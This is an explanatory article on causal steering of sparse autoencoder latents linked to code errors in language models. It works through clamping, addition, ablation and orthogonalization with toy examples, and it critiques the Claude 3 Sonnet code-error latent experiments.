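# Causal steering of code correctness with sparse autoencoder latents

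## Latents, faulty code and the question of cause

Causal steering of code correctness is a line of research on large language models, which generate text and code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers look for a quantity inside the model that correlates with programming errors, change it while the model runs, and check whether the model then treats errors differently. These quantities are the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that represents the model's internal activity as a few active units out of a very large set. Each unit is a latent, though many papers call it a feature. Most of the evidence comes from two papers. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Tahimic and Cheng (2025) studied Gemma 2 2B, a small, openly released Google model, in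 *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*.

Both began from a correlation. Some latent was active where code was faulty, or where the model was about to fail a programming problem. This does not show that the latent is part of how the model deals with errors, though it may well be. The interventions are meant to test whether it is.

### The residual stream and the sparse autoencoder

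Both models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vector through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the running state of this vector the name residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. At a given token position the stream after layer $l$ is therefore a plain sum,

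$$\mathbf{x}^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l} \mathbf{u}^{(k)},$$

where $\mathbf{x}^{(0)}$ is the vector for the token itself and $\mathbf{u}^{(k)}$ is whatever layer $k$ added. The stream does no processing of its own. What one layer writes stays there until some other layer writes its negative, and nothing in the architecture obliges a later layer to read it.

No single coordinate of the residual stream stands for "bug". Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The working assumption is that concepts correspond to directions in the space, and that a model represents more directions than there are dimensions by letting them overlap slightly (the superposition hypothesis). An SAE is a tool for recovering such directions without specifying them in advance.

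It has two parts. The encoder takes the residual stream vector $\mathbf{x}$ at one token and computes an activation for each latent $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot}\cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right).$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If the product of the encoder's weights with $\mathbf{x}$ comes to 3.2 and the bias $b_i$ is −1.2, the latent has activation 2.0; if the product comes to 0.9, the latent is off. The decoder then tries to rebuild the vector from these activations:

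$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{dec}}_{\cdot,i}.$$

A latent is active at a token when its activation $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is above zero. Its latent direction is the decoder vector $\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$, which is scaled by the activation and added to the reconstruction. The encoder weights, which determine when the latent is active, are separate learned parameters from the decoder vector.

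Training adjusts all these weights to minimise a loss, which in Templeton and colleagues' version is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{dec}}_{\cdot,i}\rVert_2\right].$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other is a penalty on activity, weighted by $\lambda$, that pushes most latents to zero on most tokens. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector because otherwise the SAE could make the penalty almost zero by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder vector to compensate. The SAEs that Tahimic and Cheng used come from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, and differ in two details. Each latent stays at zero until its input passes a learned threshold $\theta_i$ (the JumpReLU function), and the penalty is $\lambda\lVert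 a(\mathbf{x})\rVert_0$, which is $\lambda$ times the number of active latents, where $a(\mathbf{x})$ is the vector of all the activations.

The number of latents in an SAE gives some idea of how finely it describes a model's activations. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The Gemma Scope SAEs in Tahimic and Cheng's study are far smaller, with eight latents for each dimension of the residual stream, but there is one for each of the model's 26 layers.

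An SAE is trained to describe what is in the residual stream, whether or not the rest of the model uses it. Its loss contains no term for code, errors, or what the model goes on to write. Researchers assign labels such as "code error" afterwards, by looking at the texts on which a latent is active and trying to identify what they have in common.

### Reading, predicting and writing faulty code

An example from Templeton and colleagues will serve throughout. A short Python function should add two numbers, but its last line misspells a variable:

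```
def add(left, right):
    return left + rihgt
```

When someone then calls `add(1, 2)`, Python finds no variable named `rihgt`, stops, and prints a traceback, an error report showing where and why the program failed. One latent in the smallest of the three Claude SAEs is active almost continuously from the misspelled name onwards.

A language model can recognise such an error, in the limited sense that its activations at `rihgt` differ systematically from its activations at `right`, even if nothing it writes reflects the difference. It can also predict what running the code would print. If the text so far is a Python session ending in the call, a good continuation is a traceback for the misspelled version and `3` for the correct one. Finally, it can write its own code from a task description, and that code may work or fail. Researchers measure recognition on activations, prediction on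 the next tokens, and writing by running the resulting program.

A model can write working programs and still be poor at predicting what code will output. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) tested a model with 137 billion parameters on short Python problems and obtained a working program for 59.6% of them. They then asked the same model for the output of the reference solutions on given inputs. It was right 16.4% of the time when shown only the code, and no prompt format raised this above 29%. Two worked examples without the code gave better results (27.2%) than the code alone. The comparison somewhat favours writing programs, because a problem counted as solved if any of 80 attempts succeeded, while the model had only one attempt at each output. A model from 2021 is also weak by present standards. Still, the model often could not predict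 what the kind of function it could write would return, which is reason enough to treat the two abilities separately. A latent that makes a model more likely to print tracebacks may not improve the programs it writes.

The two main studies fall at different points on this division. The misspelled variable involves recognition and prediction, with the faulty code already in the model's input. Tahimic and Cheng read their latents at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code, so there is no bug to recognise. Such a latent therefore tracks something about the problem, or about the model's state after reading the problem, that correlates with later failure.

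### Unit tests, pass@1 and MBPP

Judging whether a model writes better or worse programs requires a measure of correctness. Comparing a program's text with a reference solution works badly because many different programs can do the same job. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that BLEU, a standard text-similarity score, often rated incorrect programs above correct ones. They argued instead for functional correctness, which counts a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests. Each test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the known answer.

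Since a model can produce many different programs for one problem, they reported pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes. They generated $n$ programs per problem, counted the $c$ that passed, and computed

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ programs drawn from the $n$ all fail. For $k=1$ it reduces to $(n-c)/n$, so pass@1 is $c/n$, averaged over problems. Tahimic and Cheng set the temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of tokens, to zero. The model writes one fixed program per problem, and pass@1 is the share of problems on which that program passes. This suits intervention experiments because any difference between the programs before and after comes from the intervention rather than chance.

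Their problems come from MBPP, the Mostly Basic Programming Problems, which Austin and colleagues collected from crowdworkers. It holds 974 beginner-level tasks, each with a one-sentence description, a reference solution (five lines at the median) and three tests. One task asks for a function `check` that decides whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. Its tests require `False` for 70 and 23 and `True` for 73, since 73 reversed is 37 and twice 37 is 74. Tahimic and Cheng put the description and all three tests into the prompt, followed by a comment line announcing the solution. They labeled a program correct if it passed all three tests and incorrect otherwise. The base version of Gemma 2 2B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, passed on 29.9% of the problems.

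These labels are convenient but rough, because three tests cannot prove a program correct. A function that returns `True` for 73 and `False` for everything else passes the task above. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports that on HumanEval, the benchmark of Chen and colleagues, pass@1 fell by up to 19.3% across the models with 80 times as many tests. However, Austin and colleagues found that MBPP solutions also passed tests the model had not seen, with occasional exceptions, so wrong programs that pass are probably a minority.

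The label incorrect seems to me the more troublesome of the two, because it covers so many kinds of failure.

Austin and colleagues looked at the problems their models failed most. In some, the model met only one of several constraints. In others, it solved a similar but more common problem instead. Asked for the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits, the model wrote a program that returned the largest digit. Such a program runs without errors and contains nothing like the typo `rihgt`. A latent that separates passing from failing problems could therefore be tracking difficulty or an ambiguous description, and have little to do with what a programmer would call an error in code.

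### Driving the output or accompanying it

In the example of the misspelled variable, the latent is active and the model goes on to print a traceback. Later layers may read the latent's direction from the residual stream and raise the probability of a traceback because of it. Alternatively, a different part of the computation may detect the undefined name and produce the traceback, while nothing later uses the latent's direction. In that case, the bug causes both the latent's activation and the traceback, just as a fall in air pressure both moves a barometer and brings a storm.

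Both accounts predict the same observations, so collecting more programs does not help. For a fixed model, the text up to a token determines the residual stream at that token, and therefore every latent's activation. If the latent differs between two runs, the texts must differ too, and so may everything else the model computed. Ordinary runs therefore never show the same text with the latent at two different values. To make that comparison, an experimenter has to set the latent directly. In the notation of causal inference, observation yields $P(\text{traceback} \mid f_i = v)$, the frequency of tracebacks among texts where the latent has the value $v$. The question concerns $P(\text{traceback} \mid do(f_i = v))$, the frequency when an experimenter sets the latent to $v$ and leaves the text unchanged. If the latent is a by-product, raising it on sound code should leave the model printing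 `3`.

Templeton and colleagues found that the latent was active on many kinds of faulty code. They wrote that this showed only that it "activates in response" to bugs, and then ran steering experiments to look for an effect on behaviour.

The distinction between correlation and cause was a concern before SAEs. Researchers had long trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) sets out the objection that a successful probe shows only a correlation, and the model may not use the property to make its predictions. Elazar and colleagues tested this in 2021 by removing properties from the activations and measuring how much worse the model performed. According to the summary of their work in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they concluded that how well a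 probe can predict a property is not correlated with how much the property matters to the task.

For SAE latents, there is more direct evidence that the texts on which a latent is active can be a poor guide to what it does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B and gave each latent two scores. Both scores use a list of the words that the latent's direction would promote if the model turned it straight into output. The input score measures how closely the tokens that activate the latent match the list, and the output score measures how much raising the latent makes the model produce words on the list. Few latents scored high on both. One latent in layer 8 was strongly active on the word "primary", but raising it moderately did not steer the text towards that word, and raising it further made the model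 repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero, yet raising it put hair into the story.

A latent with a low output score may still affect what the model does, however. The score measures only how strongly the latent pushes the model towards particular words, and a latent could also matter by changing what later layers compute. Both scores tended to be low in the middle layers, which is where the code error latent of Claude 3 Sonnet was found.

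An intervention can also mislead. If a model can produce the same traceback in several ways, removing one latent may change nothing even though that latent contributed to the output. Conversely, forcing a latent's activation far above its range on ordinary text may disturb the output in ways unrelated to how the model normally handles errors. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes grading interventions on completeness, roughly whether they fully change the target property, and selectivity, roughly whether they leave other properties alone. How well an experiment on code errors meets either standard depends a good deal on how the experimenter changed the residual stream.

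## How a latent is clamped, added or removed

To steer a latent, an experimenter runs the model up to some layer, changes the residual stream vector there at one or more tokens, and runs the remaining layers on the result. The methods in use all move the vector along the latent direction, but they differ in how far they move it, and for some the distance depends on the text.

A two-dimensional example shows the differences. Suppose that at some token the residual stream is $\mathbf{x}=(3,1)$, the latent direction is the unit vector $\mathbf{d}=(0.6,0.8)$, the encoder weights equal $\mathbf{d}$, and the bias is −0.6. (In a real SAE the encoder weights and the decoder vector usually differ.) The dot product of the weights and $\mathbf{x}$ is $3\times0.6+1\times0.8=2.6$, so the latent's activation is $f(\mathbf{x})=2.6-0.6=2$.

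### Clamping

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet by clamping. They split the residual stream at the middle layer into the SAE's reconstruction and an error term, which is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct:

$$\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{e}(\mathbf{x}).$$

In the reconstruction they replaced the activation of one latent $i$ with a chosen value $c$ and kept all the others. Then they added the error term back, unchanged, and ran the later layers on the sum. Because the reconstruction is a weighted sum of latent directions, replacing one activation shifts it by $(c-f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$, and the whole procedure reduces to

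$$\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + (c - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{e}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

Clamping the toy latent to 10 adds $8\mathbf{d}=(4.8,6.4)$ and gives $(7.8,7.4)$.

An experimenter who drops the error term changes the activation even without touching the latent. If the SAE reconstructs $(3,1)$ as $(2.7,1.2)$, for example, the later layers receive $(2.7,1.2)$. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet missed a sizeable part of the activations, so dropping the error could change the output substantially, and that change would be hard to separate from the effect of the clamp.

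The value $c$ can also be negative. Clamping the toy latent to −10 adds $-12\mathbf{d}=(-7.2,-9.6)$ and gives $(-4.2,-8.6)$. No text could give the latent a value of −10, since ReLU never returns a number below zero. The code error latent is already at or near zero on sound code, so clamping it to zero gives it a value it would also have on sound code. A clamp to −10 goes well below that, and the SAE's training gives negative values no meaning. *AbsTopK* (2025) states the usual interpretation, in which a negative value suppresses the latent's concept and a positive one encourages it. That interpretation assumes that reversing a direction reverses its effect on later layers. This may be true, but it can be checked only from the model's output. The encoder can't be used to check it, because it returns zero at $(-4.2,-8.6)$, as it does whenever the latent is off.

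A clamp fixes one latent in the reconstruction, but the new vector may activate others. For example, a second latent with encoder weights $(1,0)$ and a bias of −3.5 is off at $(3,1)$ but would have an activation of 4.3 at $(7.8,7.4)$. Such side effects are common enough that Duan (2026) tried to predict them in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*. Duan steered along the directions of 300 latents in each of four models and recorded how consistent the effect was across texts and how many latents in a later layer changed. Properties measured beforehand, such as how closely other latent directions cluster around the chosen one, predicted part of the result. The predictions were weakest for Gemma 2 2B.

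### Adding a multiple of the direction

The other common method adds the same vector whatever the latent's activation:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}.$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient. Tahimic and Cheng used this formula on Gemma 2 2B. They took it, with much of their method, from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied latents that separate names the model can recall facts about from names it cannot. Ferrando and colleagues justify the formula by noting that raising a latent's activation by $\alpha$ adds $\alpha$ times its direction to the reconstruction, the same property that clamping relies on.

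With $\alpha=8$, addition turns $(3,1)$ into $(7.8,7.4)$, the same result as clamping to 10. At other tokens the two methods give different results. Suppose the next token's vector is $(2,-1)$. Its product with the encoder weights is 0.4, which the bias brings below zero, so the latent is off. Clamping adds $10\mathbf{d}$ and gives $(8,7)$, while addition still adds $8\mathbf{d}$ and gives $(6.8,5.4)$. Before the intervention, the latent contributed $2\mathbf{d}$ at the first token and nothing at the second. Clamping makes the contribution $10\mathbf{d}$ at both, while addition makes it $10\mathbf{d}$ at the first and $8\mathbf{d}$ at the second, which preserves the difference of $2\mathbf{d}$.

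For faulty code, the differences in the latent's activation between tokens may be the useful part of the signal. In the function with the misspelled `rihgt`, they indicate where the error starts. Clamping the latent over the whole prompt gives it the same value at `def`, `left` and `rihgt`. If later layers use the latent to locate a bug, the clamp removes the location and leaves at most a general signal that something is wrong.

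Clamping can also raise a latent on some tokens and lower it on others. For example, clamping to 5 raises a latent that is at 0 and lowers one that is at 8. Duan chose addition for this reason. The problem doesn't arise when the clamp value is higher than any the latent reaches on ordinary text, because clamping then raises the latent on every token.

### Zero ablation and projection

Zero ablation is a clamp to zero:

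$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}.$$

In the toy case, ablation subtracts $2\mathbf{d}$ and gives $(1.8,-0.6)$. At the token $(2,-1)$, where the latent is off, it changes nothing. Ablation therefore tests what a latent contributes on a particular text, whereas addition tests how the model responds to the direction whether or not the latent is active. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) makes the same distinction between a steering edit, which is fixed in advance, and an ablation edit, which varies with the prompt. Ablating a latent that is inactive throughout a prompt has no effect, even if adding its direction would greatly change the output.

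The size of an ablation is also a poor guide to its effect. Guo and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B complete the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and ablated two latents separately. One ablation changed the activations four times as much as the other but hardly affected the probability of "Turkish". The smaller one raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose the example afterwards to illustrate the point, so it shows that such cases exist but provides little evidence of how common they are.

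A variant called mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of texts. If the toy latent's average were 1.5, mean ablation would give $(2.7,0.6)$ at the first token. At the second token it would switch the latent on and give $(2.9,0.2)$, even though "ablation" normally means removal.

One formula covers all of these. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tested whether latents associated with wrong answers to multiple-choice questions also cause them, and wrote every intervention as

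$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (\tau - f(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d},$$

where $\tau$ is a target activation. Setting $\tau=0$ gives zero ablation, and setting $\tau$ to the average gives mean ablation. For upward steering they set $\tau=f(\mathbf{x})+\lambda\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the latent's activation and $\lambda$ is 1, 2 or 4. The current activation then cancels, and what remains is plain addition with $\alpha=\lambda\sigma$.

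Projection does not use the encoder at all. It removes the whole component of the residual stream along the direction:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{d}.$$

At the first token, $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{d}$ is 2.6, and projection gives $(1.44,-1.08)$, which is perpendicular to $\mathbf{d}$. At the second token, the dot product is 0.4, so projection changes $(2,-1)$ to $(1.76,-1.32)$ even though the latent is off.

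| Operation | At $(3,1)$, latent active at 2 | At $(2,-1)$, latent off |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 10 | $(7.8,\ 7.4)$ | $(8,\ 7)$ |
| Clamp to −10 | $(-4.2,\ -8.6)$ | $(-4,\ -9)$ |
| Add $8\mathbf{d}$ | $(7.8,\ 7.4)$ | $(6.8,\ 5.4)$ |
| Zero ablation | $(1.8,\ -0.6)$ | $(2,\ -1)$ |
| Projection | $(1.44,\ -1.08)$ | $(1.76,\ -1.32)$ |

Zero ablation leaves a component of 0.6 along $\mathbf{d}$ at the first token, and projection leaves none. In the toy case, the encoder's bias accounts for the difference. In a real model, other latents whose directions overlap with $\mathbf{d}$ and the part of the stream that the SAE cannot reconstruct also contribute to the component. Projection removes these contributions too, which makes it more complete but less selective than zero ablation, so damage to the model after projection does not necessarily come from the loss of the latent.

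### Weight orthogonalization

Both removals act at one layer, and a later layer can write the same direction back into the stream. Weight orthogonalization prevents this by editing the model itself. Ferrando and colleagues took the technique from work by Arditi and colleagues on how models refuse harmful requests, and Tahimic and Cheng applied it to code. For every matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}$ that writes to the residual stream, they computed

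$$\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}^{\text{new}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{out}} - \mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\,\mathbf{d}^{\top}\mathbf{d},$$

with $\mathbf{d}$ as a row vector of length 1. Each row of the matrix loses its component along $\mathbf{d}$, so whatever the layer computes, its output through that matrix is perpendicular to the direction.

Suppose the vector $(3,1)$ is the sum of two such outputs, $(1,-1)$ and $(2,2)$. Their components along $\mathbf{d}$ are −0.2 and 2.8. Removing those components leaves $(1.12,-0.84)$ and $(0.32,-0.24)$, which add up to $(1.44,-1.08)$, the same result as projecting $(3,1)$ directly. In a working model the two results would not match exactly, because the edit to the first layer changes the stream that the second layer reads and may therefore change the second layer's output.

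Orthogonalization is permanent, has no coefficient to tune, and applies to every token. It also affects layers other than the one where the latent was found. For example, it removes a direction that tracks correctness in layer 16 from layer 3 as well, where that direction may have some other use. If the edited model can no longer write programs, the direction mattered somewhere, but perhaps in a different layer and perhaps for something unrelated to correctness.

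### Layers and token positions

The layer determines how much of the model can respond to an intervention. After a change in the middle of the network, many later layers can still compute something from the new vector. Near the output, few layers remain, and the change acts mostly by raising the probability of words linked to the latent's direction. Templeton and colleagues had SAEs for only one layer and could not compare layers, whereas researchers who use Gemma Scope choose both the layer and the latent.

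Studies differ more in which token positions they edit. Templeton and colleagues clamped latents at every position of every input. Ferrando and colleagues added their directions at the last token of a name and at the tokens that close the user's instruction. Nourbakhsh and colleagues edited every token in a chosen span, such as the question or the list of options. In their zero ablations, Guo and colleagues edited every position except the first.

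The choice of which tokens to edit matters because a change at one token can reach the others only through attention, the part of each layer that copies information between positions. Ferrando and colleagues found that raising the latent for unknown names on the last token of a name in Gemma 2 2B made later attention heads that normally extract facts about the name attend less to that token. Editing a single position does not directly change how the model represents the rest of the text. Editing every position is more likely to have a visible effect, but it creates a condition that no real program produces, since even very bad code does not drive the error latent to its maximum on every bracket and line break.

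### Units of strength

The value 10 in the toy example is a raw activation. Templeton and colleagues use "a clamp to 10" to mean ten times the highest activation the latent reached on the SAE's training data. If the toy latent's maximum were 4, their clamp to 10 would set it to 40, add $38\mathbf{d}$, and give $(25.8,31.4)$.

They mostly tried values between −10 and 10, and usually had to go beyond the observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because they changed one latent at a time, whereas several related latents tend to be active together on real text. An unusually large change to one latent would then make up for the related latents that were left unchanged. This is plausible, but it means that the clearest effects come from states the model does not reach by itself.

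At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down and repeated a single token indefinitely. A likely cause is that each layer normalizes its input before using it, which discards the vector's length and keeps mainly its direction. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves that, because of this step, the total that later layers add to the stream stays bounded however large the coefficient is. The added vector keeps growing with the coefficient, so it eventually becomes much larger than everything else in the stream. If $200\mathbf{d}$ is added to both toy tokens and the results are scaled to length 1, they become roughly $(0.607,0.795)$ and $(0.609,0.793)$. The two tokens originally pointed in quite different directions but are now almost the same, which leaves later layers with little information about the original text.

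Below that extreme, the output may not change smoothly as the coefficient increases. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B where Leo Barnhorst, a player it has no information about, was born. Without steering, it gave a made-up birthplace, Berlin. At coefficients of 200 and 300 it declined to answer, at 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and at 600 it declined again. From 700 upwards, most answers began with stray characters or word fragments. An experimenter who tried only 500 would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the intervention's effect.

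In their main experiments they used coefficients between 400 and 550, about twice the length (norm) of the residual stream at the relevant layers. The effect of a given coefficient depends on that length. Adding $8\mathbf{d}$ to $(3,1)$ turns the vector by about 25 degrees, but adding it to $(30,10)$, which points the same way and is ten times as long, turns it by only about 7 degrees. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out that the size of the push also depends on the length of $\mathbf{d}$, unless researchers first scale it to length 1.

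The stream also tends to lengthen from layer to layer, since each layer adds to it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) derives that, in the simplest case, where all the additions have equal length and are perpendicular to one another, the stream's length grows with the square root of their number. By that rule, the stream would be only 25% longer at layer 25 than at layer 16. Real models can depart sharply from this rule. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports norms of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24 in a model with about 2 billion parameters.

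A common remedy is to state the strength as a fraction of the stream's norm. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this token by token:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert_2\,\mathbf{d}.$$

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) instead keeps a raw coefficient and reports its ratio to the typical norm at the layer. Even on this relative scale, a push of one norm can be large. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which studies a model that judges hazards in images, reports a residual stream norm between 244 and 391 and an average difference between frightening and neutral scenes between 33 and 59. A push of one norm would have been about seven times as large as that difference.

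Steering at the same strength relative to the residual stream's norm can disrupt the output more at one layer than at another. In *Look Before You Steer*, the steering strength for a given coefficient scaled with that norm, so the relative strength was the same at layers 22 and 24, but the text became incoherent at layer 24.

These complications affect the evidence from Gemma 2 2B, where Tahimic and Cheng used raw coefficients of 29 at layer 16 and 287 at layer 25. The tenfold ratio does not measure how much more the second intervention disturbed the model. The same problem affects their control direction, a latent from layer 1 with no link to correctness, to which they applied the same two coefficients. Relative to the size of the stream at each layer, a coefficient of 29 may be a much larger or smaller change at layer 1 than at layer 16. A control from the same layer as the steered latent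 would have avoided this problem.

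## Raising and lowering the code error latent in Claude 3 Sonnet

The latent that is active at `rihgt` is labeled 1M/1013764, meaning it is number 1,013,764 in the smallest of the three SAEs. Templeton and colleagues first examined which texts activate it, then clamped it on three short Python prompts. The evidence that it influences how Claude 3 Sonnet handles errors comes from those three runs.

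### What activates the latent

The misspelled variable activates the latent in Python, and similar misspellings activate it in C and in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp whose syntax resembles neither. It was the only latent Templeton and colleagues had clearly found to span many languages. Their latents for Python syntax carried over to some extent to Java but not to more distant languages such as Haskell. The code error latent stayed off when they tried the same misspelling in English prose, in a request to simplify walking directions that included "turn rihgt". It also responds to code errors other than typos, such as `1 / 0` and a function call to print a message −1 times. In the dataset examples, they found it active on array overflows, assertions that cannot be true (`1==2`), attempts to add a string to an integer, writes to a null pointer and programs that exit with an error code. The strongest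 examples include an import of a module named `notAValidPythonModule` and a function named `thisFunctionCrashes`, which the code defines and then passes to another function. They concluded that the latent represents a broad variety of errors in code, though they suspected that many other latents represent particular kinds.

### An error message for sound code

The first prompt was the transcript of a Python session. It opened with Python's version banner, defined `add` correctly and called `add(1, 2)`, so the right continuation was `3`. With the latent clamped to three times its maximum, the model wrote a traceback ending in a `TypeError` for using `+` with the unsupported operand types `'int'` and `'int'`.

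Python prints this message when a program tries to add, say, an integer and a string, but never for two integers. The traceback also placed the error in a file called `add.py` in a Documents folder, although the function had been typed into an interactive session. When the function did contain the typo, the unsteered model correctly gave the source as `<stdin>`. The invented traceback otherwise fits the code well, since it quotes the line `return left + right` and identifies the types of both arguments.

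Templeton and colleagues take this as evidence that the latent affects behaviour in line with its label. The latent represents errors in code, and raising it makes the model respond as it would to an error. Later in the paper, they write that the latent can make Claude "believe" that correct code will throw exceptions.

A less ambitious explanation is that the latent direction promotes the text of error messages. In some of the strongest examples, an error message comes next. In one, the call that passes `thisFunctionCrashes` to another function is followed directly by `stdin:`, apparently the start of an error report. A latent that helped the model predict such reports would be active on many of the same texts as a latent for errors. If this explanation is right, the clamp only needs to make `Traceback` the most likely next word. Any good language model would then quote the function's own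 line and name the types of its arguments, because tracebacks normally include these details. The details that fit the code are therefore no evidence for the more ambitious explanation. One could check this by giving the unsteered model the same session with `Traceback` already written after the call. If its continuation resembled the steered one, the clamp would have contributed little beyond the first word.

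Some of the activation evidence counts against the simplest version of this explanation. In the example with −1 repeats, the function loops over `range(n)`, which is empty for a negative number, so Python prints nothing and reports no error. A program that exits with an error code may also print nothing. The latent is therefore active in places where no error message follows, though the model may have wrongly expected one. But the texts that activate a latent do not determine what its direction promotes, because the encoder weights and the decoder vector are separate parameters.

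A better test would separate the failure of the code from the text that usually reports it. Suppose the session defines `add` correctly and then continues:

```
>>> try:
...     print(add(1, 2))
... except Exception:
...     print("lemon")
...
```

Python runs the line after `try` and, if that line raises an error, prints `lemon` instead of a traceback. If the clamp makes the model predict that `add` will fail, the model should continue with `lemon`. If the clamp only makes error messages more likely, the model should still write a traceback or print `3`. The unsteered model would first have to get such prompts right, and the word `Exception` might activate the latent by itself, so the experimenter would need to test several variants of the prompt.

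### The output of the corrected program

In the second experiment, Templeton and colleagues put the misspelled `rihgt` back into the function. The unsteered model wrote an accurate traceback ending in a `NameError` for the undefined name `rihgt`. When they clamped the latent to −5 times its maximum, the model printed `3`.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes this as the model predicting what the code would have produced without the bug. That describes the output correctly, but the model could have arrived at `3` in more than one way. If the negative clamp made the text of error messages very improbable, the model had to write something else, and the most likely ordinary output after `add(1, 2)` is `3`, which can be guessed from the function's name and the two numbers. The model could have detected the undefined name and still printed `3`, because the clamp had blocked the usual way of reporting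 it.

Changing the function would rule out the crudest version of this explanation:

```
>>> def f(left, right):
...     return 7 * left - rihgt
...
>>> f(4, 2)
```

Here the name `f` does not indicate what the function does, so a steered model that printed `26` must have used the function's body and treated `rihgt` as `right`. But it might have done so only because the clamp ruled out a traceback. The `try` block is more informative because, with the typo in `add`, the correct prediction is `lemon`, which is not an error message. If the negative clamp makes the model overlook the bug, it should print `3`, but if the clamp only suppresses error messages, it should still print `lemon`.

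One could also use a bug that raises no error. If `add` returned `left - right`, then `add(1, 2)` would print `-1`. A clamp that made the model overlook faults might change its prediction to `3`, whereas a clamp that suppressed error messages would leave it at `-1`. One would first have to check whether the latent is active on such a function. Nearly all the examples Templeton and colleagues list are operations that fail or are invalid, rather than valid operations that do the wrong thing. Many programs that fail unit tests have bugs of the second kind, and the latent may have little to do with them.

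The second experiment clamped the latent to −5 times its maximum activation, a much larger change than switching it off. On a token where the latent is at its maximum, zero ablation would subtract the latent direction once at that strength, while the clamp subtracts it six times. Where the latent is already off, the clamp still subtracts it five times. The experiment therefore shows that a strong push against the direction can prevent a traceback, but not whether the latent's ordinary activation at `rihgt` produces the traceback. Clamping the latent to zero would test that much more directly. If the `NameError` disappeared, that would be good evidence that the model relies on this latent for its prediction. If it remained, other latents would be enough to produce it. Templeton and colleagues ran zero ablations on other prompts, but the main text reports none for this one.

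### Rewriting the function

The third prompt was the same as the second except for an extra `>>>` at the end, which is Python's prompt for a new line of code. Templeton and colleagues again clamped the latent to −5 times its maximum. The model wrote a second definition of `add`, with `right` spelled correctly, and called the function again.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes the model's code rewriting as surprising. It also calls the example "somewhat delicate", because the rewriting is sensitive to the details of the prompt, but says that its happening at all still points to "a deep connection" between the latent and the model's understanding of bugs.

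This reading is hard to reconcile with their account of the second experiment, in which the clamp supposedly led the model to ignore the bug. To retype the function without the bug, the model must have detected it under the same clamp. Both accounts can be true if other latents still carried information about the typo, which is possible given that Templeton and colleagues expect many latents for errors. But then the clamp did not remove the model's recognition of the bug, and the second result begins to look more like suppressed output.

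The prompt may explain much of the rewriting. It shows a call to `add` followed by no output and a new marker, which is unusual in a Python session. Someone who had mistyped a function would naturally retype it at that point. Once the model has begun to retype a function with the parameters `left` and `right`, the most predictable last word is `right` rather than the misspelling.

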